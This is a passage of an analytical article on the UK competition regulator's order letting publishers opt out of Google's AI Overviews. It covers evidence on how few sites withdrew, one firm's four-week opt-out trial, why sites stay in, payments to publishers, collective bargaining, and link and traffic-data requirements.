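One of the main disputes was over page-level control. Publishers said it would let them withhold their most valuable articles while leaving the rest in AI answers, and two of them said Google could provide it with a tag like those it already uses. Google replied that it would have to crawl pages repeatedly, which would burden both sides, and that users would get inconsistent answers. The CMA saw no evidence that more crawling was necessary. Google later confirmed that the control was feasible but asked for nine months to build it, which the CMA granted.

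Many publishers wanted a stronger remedy that would make Google use separate crawlers for search and AI. They didn't trust Google to respect a setting they couldn't check from outside. Google called separate crawlers an extreme remedy that would disrupt search. The CMA thought the two approaches would be about equally effective, since it would have to monitor Google's internal systems in either case. It chose the setting because it was cheaper.

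### Whether sites left

Liu studied the sites that seemed most likely to opt out, about 22,000 that already blocked at least one AI crawler, including 14,638 that blocked Google-Extended. Liu compared them with about 180,000 sites that blocked none.

Only a site's owner can see whether the setting is on, so Liu inferred withdrawals from the results pages. A site that opts out should keep its rank in the ordinary results but disappear from the sources of overviews. If an overview still cites a site, the owner can't have excluded the whole site. Sites can also lose citations for other reasons, so if anything, this method should overcount complete withdrawals.

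The first check used records from Serpstat, a search data company, which list each site's 50 most recent citations in overviews. Among the 14,871 sites that block AI and had a full list of 50, more than 99.5 percent had a citation dated 6 September or later, almost a week after the setting became available.

Liu looked for later withdrawals in archived US results pages for 129,057 keywords, using two pages per keyword from before 31 August and one from after. The next table gives the share of sites blocking Google-Extended that ranked in the top ten but had no citations in a given period.

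| Number of results pages on which the site ranked | 22 June to 26 July | 27 July to 30 August | 31 August to 4 October | 5 October to 19 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.7% | 61.6% | 61.7% | 61.5% |
| 5 to 9 | 10.2% | 13.3% | 14.2% | 7.3% |
| 20 or more | 1.3% | 0.4% | 2.4% | 0.4% |

The last two columns would be clearly higher than the first two if many sites had left, but they are not. The only increase among the largest sites, to 2.4 percent, came from eight sites, and overviews later cited six of them again. There was also no lasting increase among sites that blocked other AI crawlers or sites that blocked none.

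These shares could hide a small withdrawal, because most sites that rank on a single page have no citation there anyway. Liu therefore also followed the same sites on the same keywords, using a difference-in-differences model. Leaving out a similar term for sites that blocked only other companies' crawlers, it is

*chance of a citation = page effect + site-and-keyword effect + rank effect + β × blocks Google-Extended × after 31 August*

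The page effect removes any change Google made to a particular overview, and the site-and-keyword effect removes lasting differences between sites. β should be negative if the blockers left the overviews at a higher rate than other sites, but it was positive. With a cap on the weight of very large sites, the blockers' citation rate, which started at about 43 percent, rose by 1.1 percentage points relative to sites that blocked nothing.

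The blockers had already been gaining slightly before the setting opened. Allowing for that trend reduces the estimate to 0.3 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.9 to +1.5. If 2 percent of the blockers had left, their citation rate would have fallen by about 0.9 points (2 percent of 43). Extra withdrawals by more than about 2 percent of them are therefore unlikely, even under the most cautious version of the result.

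Without the cap, the estimate was −2.6 points, and Amazon, PubMed Central (an archive of medical research) and Reddit accounted for nearly all of it. On a set of keywords that Liu followed from August to November, Amazon's citation rate fell from 60 to 25 percent in the first week and then recovered to 37 percent. But the rates for eBay and Home Depot, which did not block Google-Extended, fell about as much. Google probably changed how it chose sources, which would explain Amazon's drop without withdrawal.

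One large site, Reuters, may have opted out. In September, overviews cited Reuters on half of the pages where it ranked, but between 2 and 19 November they cited it on none of 108 pages. Its ordinary listings kept their snippets, as they would under the new setting. Reuters hasn't said whether it used the setting, although one of its managers said in June that it would probably test it. Of the 423 AI-blocking sites that Liu could follow individually, only Reuters fell to zero citations. However, one of 386 sites also fell to zero in the same test before the setting became available, so the drop for Reuters could have another cause.

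Even Penske and Chegg stayed in AI Overviews. Before 31 August, Overviews cited Penske's sites on 38 percent of the results pages where those sites ranked, compared with 43 percent in October and November. Chegg's rate rose from 31 to 35 percent over the same period.

### What the method could miss

The archived pages wouldn't show that a site had opted out if it did so for only a week or two between captures. A site that excluded only one directory would still be cited for its other pages, although the model would detect this if enough sites did it. The results pages also come from the United States. British sites got the setting first, but Liu found no sign of early withdrawals among the 54 UK blockers that appeared often enough to track.

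Blocking an AI crawler also doesn't reliably show that a site wants to leave overviews. Nearly two thirds of the sites that blocked Google-Extended did so through Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company that lets sites block a ready-made list of crawlers in one click. However, the result was much the same for 3,014 publishers and news sites that had written the rule themselves.

Eleven weeks may be too short to show how many sites will eventually withdraw, so Liu looked at how quickly sites had adopted earlier controls. About half of the sites that now block OpenAI's training crawler did so within 60 days of the option appearing, compared with 22 to 29 percent for Google-Extended. If use of the new setting grows as slowly as use of Google-Extended did, the final number of withdrawals could be three to five times the number so far. If Reuters counts as a withdrawal, that would still be only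 about 1 percent of the AI-blocking sites that Liu followed individually, or about 6 percent at the upper end of the margin of error.

### Zyppy's four weeks outside

According to Liu, the only website whose owner has publicly confirmed using the setting is that of Zyppy, a firm that advises websites on search. *We Opted Out of Google AI Search* (Shepard, 2026) describes what happened when the site opted out on 1 September and opted back in 28 days later.

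Zyppy's links stopped appearing in AI answers within an hour of the site opting out. Users had previously seen them there 500 to 1,000 times a day. The site still ranked first in the ordinary results for some searches. Liu's records also show that Overviews stopped citing Zyppy. They cited it on 6 of the 10 pages where it ranked shortly before the setting became available, and on none of the 7 where it ranked during the trial.

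Google didn't tell Zyppy how many clicks came from AI answers, so Shepard estimated the number by comparing total clicks with the setting on and off. AI answers had supplied about 10 percent of the times Google showed a link to the site, and Shepard estimates that people clicked those links 0.9 percent of the time. The rate for all the site's links on Google was about 0.4 percent, so AI answers supplied roughly

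*0.10 × 0.9 ÷ 0.4 = 22%*

of its clicks from Google. Shepard's own figure is 21 percent, or 23 percent including a small rise in clicks on ordinary results when the site also appeared in the overview.

That would be a large loss, but the estimate rests on very few clicks. At a rate of 0.9 percent, 500 to 1,000 appearances a day produce five to nine clicks. A small change in rankings or in demand during September could explain much of the difference, and the trial had no comparison site. Zyppy also works hard to earn citations, as Shepard acknowledges, so most sites probably have less to lose. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, the source links in overviews received only about 8 percent of all clicks.

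Other tests suggest that citations bring a typical page little traffic. Southern (2026), in *Google AI Impressions Moved With No Clear Traffic Change In 10 Tests*, reports one company's experiments with changes to web pages. Most of the changes that affected how often pages appeared in AI answers had no clear effect on organic traffic. But these tests could easily miss a small benefit. If AI answers supply 8 percent of a page's clicks, appearing in 20 percent more answers would raise its traffic by less than 2 percent.

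### Why a site might stay

Sites may have stayed because being cited benefits them, because one site's leaving can't undo the harm that overviews do, or for both reasons.

In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, the first organic result got about 12 clicks per 100 searches with an overview and 23 without one. Suppose the source links in the overview attract 3 more clicks per 100 searches in total, and the top-ranked site gets one of them when the overview also links to its rivals.

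| Who leaves | What Google shows | Clicks to the top site per 100 searches |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | An overview that cites the site and its rivals | 13 |
| Only the top site | An overview written from its rivals' pages | 12 |
| Everyone except the top site | An overview written from its pages alone | 15 |
| Everyone | No overview | 23 |

If only the top site opts out, it gets 12 clicks instead of 13, and the overview still answers the question and pushes the site's ordinary link down the page. If every site opts out and the overview disappears, the top site gains ten clicks. Its decision to stay therefore shows only that 13 clicks are better than 12, not that it is better off with overviews than without them.

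A boycott would be hard to sustain, even though the top site would gain by joining one. If all its rivals had opted out, the top site would get 15 clicks per 100 searches by staying in and 23 by opting out, because the overview would then have no sources. But a site in tenth place would do better by staying in. It might get 2 clicks per 100 searches without an overview and 1.5 from its ordinary link with one. As the only remaining source, it could also get all 3 clicks from the overview's links, for a total of 4.5. Google might need only one such site to keep writing the answer.

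Even if every site opted out, Google might still show overviews. It could use its own data or content it had paid for, or let the model answer from what it learned in training. About 9 percent of the health overviews that Agnoli and colleagues collected cited no sources. The CMA's order lets publishers refuse to let Google train on their content in future, but Google doesn't have to remove what its models have already learned. If the overview stayed without any citations, the top site would get 12 clicks, the same as if it alone had opted out.

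A publisher with material that nobody else has is in a stronger position. If Google can't answer a question without one newspaper's investigation, that newspaper can remove the overview by opting out alone and get all 23 clicks. Such cases may be rare, because other sites often repeat the main facts of an exclusive story within hours. They may also involve only a few of a newspaper's pages, which the present setting can't withhold separately. If publishers start to withhold individual pages in 2027, that would suggest that few used the setting before partly because it lacked page-level control.

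Liu's results fit this example but can't show which reason matters more. Some owners may also be waiting for someone else to go first, or may not know what they would lose. In June, Southern (2026) pointed out in *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out* that Google was introducing the control without the click data sites needed to decide whether to use it.

### Payment

An opt-out could help publishers even if they never use it, if the threat to leave made Google pay them to stay. The CMA had this in mind when it said the order would put publishers in a stronger position to negotiate. But in the example, a site that leaves on its own loses a click, so its threat gives it no bargaining power. If all the sites could credibly threaten to leave together, the top site could ask for up to the value of ten clicks per 100 searches, or about 20 cents if each visit earns two cents.

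Google is already testing payments to publishers. The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews* reports that the amounts depend on how much a publisher's content contributes to AI answers in search and other products. One publisher earned more than $1 million in a year and another has received roughly $50,000 to $60,000, according to Slashdot's *Google Reportedly Tests Paying Publishers For AI Search Results* (2026).

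These sums are hard to judge without knowing how much traffic the publishers lost. At advertising rates of $9 to $31 per thousand page views, $55,000 would replace the revenue from 1.8 to 6.1 million page views. That could be generous for a specialist site but trivial for a national newspaper. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely* that publishers in the pilot complain that the payments are uneven, unpredictable and difficult to track from month to month in Search Console.

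Some respondents to the CMA's consultation said that an opt-out wouldn't secure fair payment, because overviews are too prominent for publishers to leave. They asked the CMA to speed up its work on payment terms, but it decided to monitor the effects of the order first. The CMA has since told Parliament that it is ready to propose further measures, "including work on payment for content if needed" (CMA). Google is paying some publishers voluntarily, but it denied in the US lawsuits that sites can dictate its terms.

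Agarwal and Sen think paying publishers for each citation could help in the meantime but would leave out much of what a visit is worth, such as the chance to win a subscriber or learn what readers want. Licensing fees could also make publishers financially dependent on Google. Larger publishers would probably get better deals, which could leave small sites further behind.

### Collective bargaining

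Publishers could gain more by negotiating as a group. If enough of them made a credible threat to leave, they might never have to do so. Liu suggests that payment, attribution and collective bargaining are more likely remedies than each site's right to leave.

But the order gives each publisher the right to opt out separately and doesn't set up collective negotiation. A group of publishers would also need to include most of the sites that could answer the same questions, not just the best-known newspapers. For a search about removing a stain, those sites might include magazines, shops, forums and one-person blogs, many of which share no trade association. News about a country's politics may be easier to withhold because fewer organizations produce it.

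Davies and Cohen went further and told the CMA it should require Google to license content. They pointed out that an EU directive had already given publishers a right to refuse or charge a fee, but that Google's stronger bargaining position had undermined that right. Google invited the publishers in its payment pilot, and their names aren't public, which makes it harder for other publishers to use those deals as a benchmark. Google also told the CMA that parts of the order risked restricting it more heavily than its AI rivals, and a compulsory license that applied only to Google would give it more reason to object.

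### Clearer links and traffic figures

Many publishers asked the CMA to set a minimum standard for crediting sources or to require "prominent" links. Google said it already had good reasons to credit sources and that strict rules could force it to display dozens of irrelevant or unreliable pages. It also argued that publishers might get fewer clicks as a result. The CMA required clear and accurate attribution but left the design to Google.

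Google said in June 2026 that it had made changes of its own, adding more links to its AI answers, along with previews of the linked websites (Hutchinson, 2026, *Google looks to ease publisher concerns over the impact of AI Overviews*). But by November, the first link in a typical overview had moved further down the text.

Better links would probably recover only a small part of the lost traffic. When an overview appeared at the top of the page in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, outside websites together got 32 clicks per 100 searches instead of 60. If 3 of those 32 clicks came from the overview's source links, doubling those 3 would bring the total to 35. The links would have to attract about ten times as many clicks to make up the whole loss. Better links could still help users who want to check an answer.

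Publishers also wanted separate traffic figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode, because people use the two differently. Google replied that users increasingly move between them and that separate figures would fluctuate too much to be useful. The CMA accepted combined figures for impressions, clicks and click rates, which can mislead. Suppose people click a site's links 2 percent of the time in AI Overviews and 1 percent of the time in AI Mode. If the site appears equally often in both, its combined click rate is 1.5 percent. If AI Mode's share of those appearances rises to three quarters, the combined rate falls to 1.25 percent, even though the rate within each feature is unchanged.

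The CMA did side with publishers on data about the quality of visits. Google argued that publishers could already judge this from Search Console and their own records. The CMA disagreed, and *The publisher conduct requirement* (CMA, 2026) says that Google must supply referral data for visits from AI features. Publishers can then test Google's claim that AI answers send them better visits by checking whether those visitors stay longer, subscribe or buy more.

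With these figures, Zyppy would have had to guess much less about what it would lose by leaving. But the figures cover only the visits that AI answers send, not the visits that AI answers prevent. Some publishers asked for data that would let them compare AI features with ordinary search, but the CMA didn't add that to the order. Google could repeat the experiments on a random sample of its own users to measure the lost visits, and publish the results.
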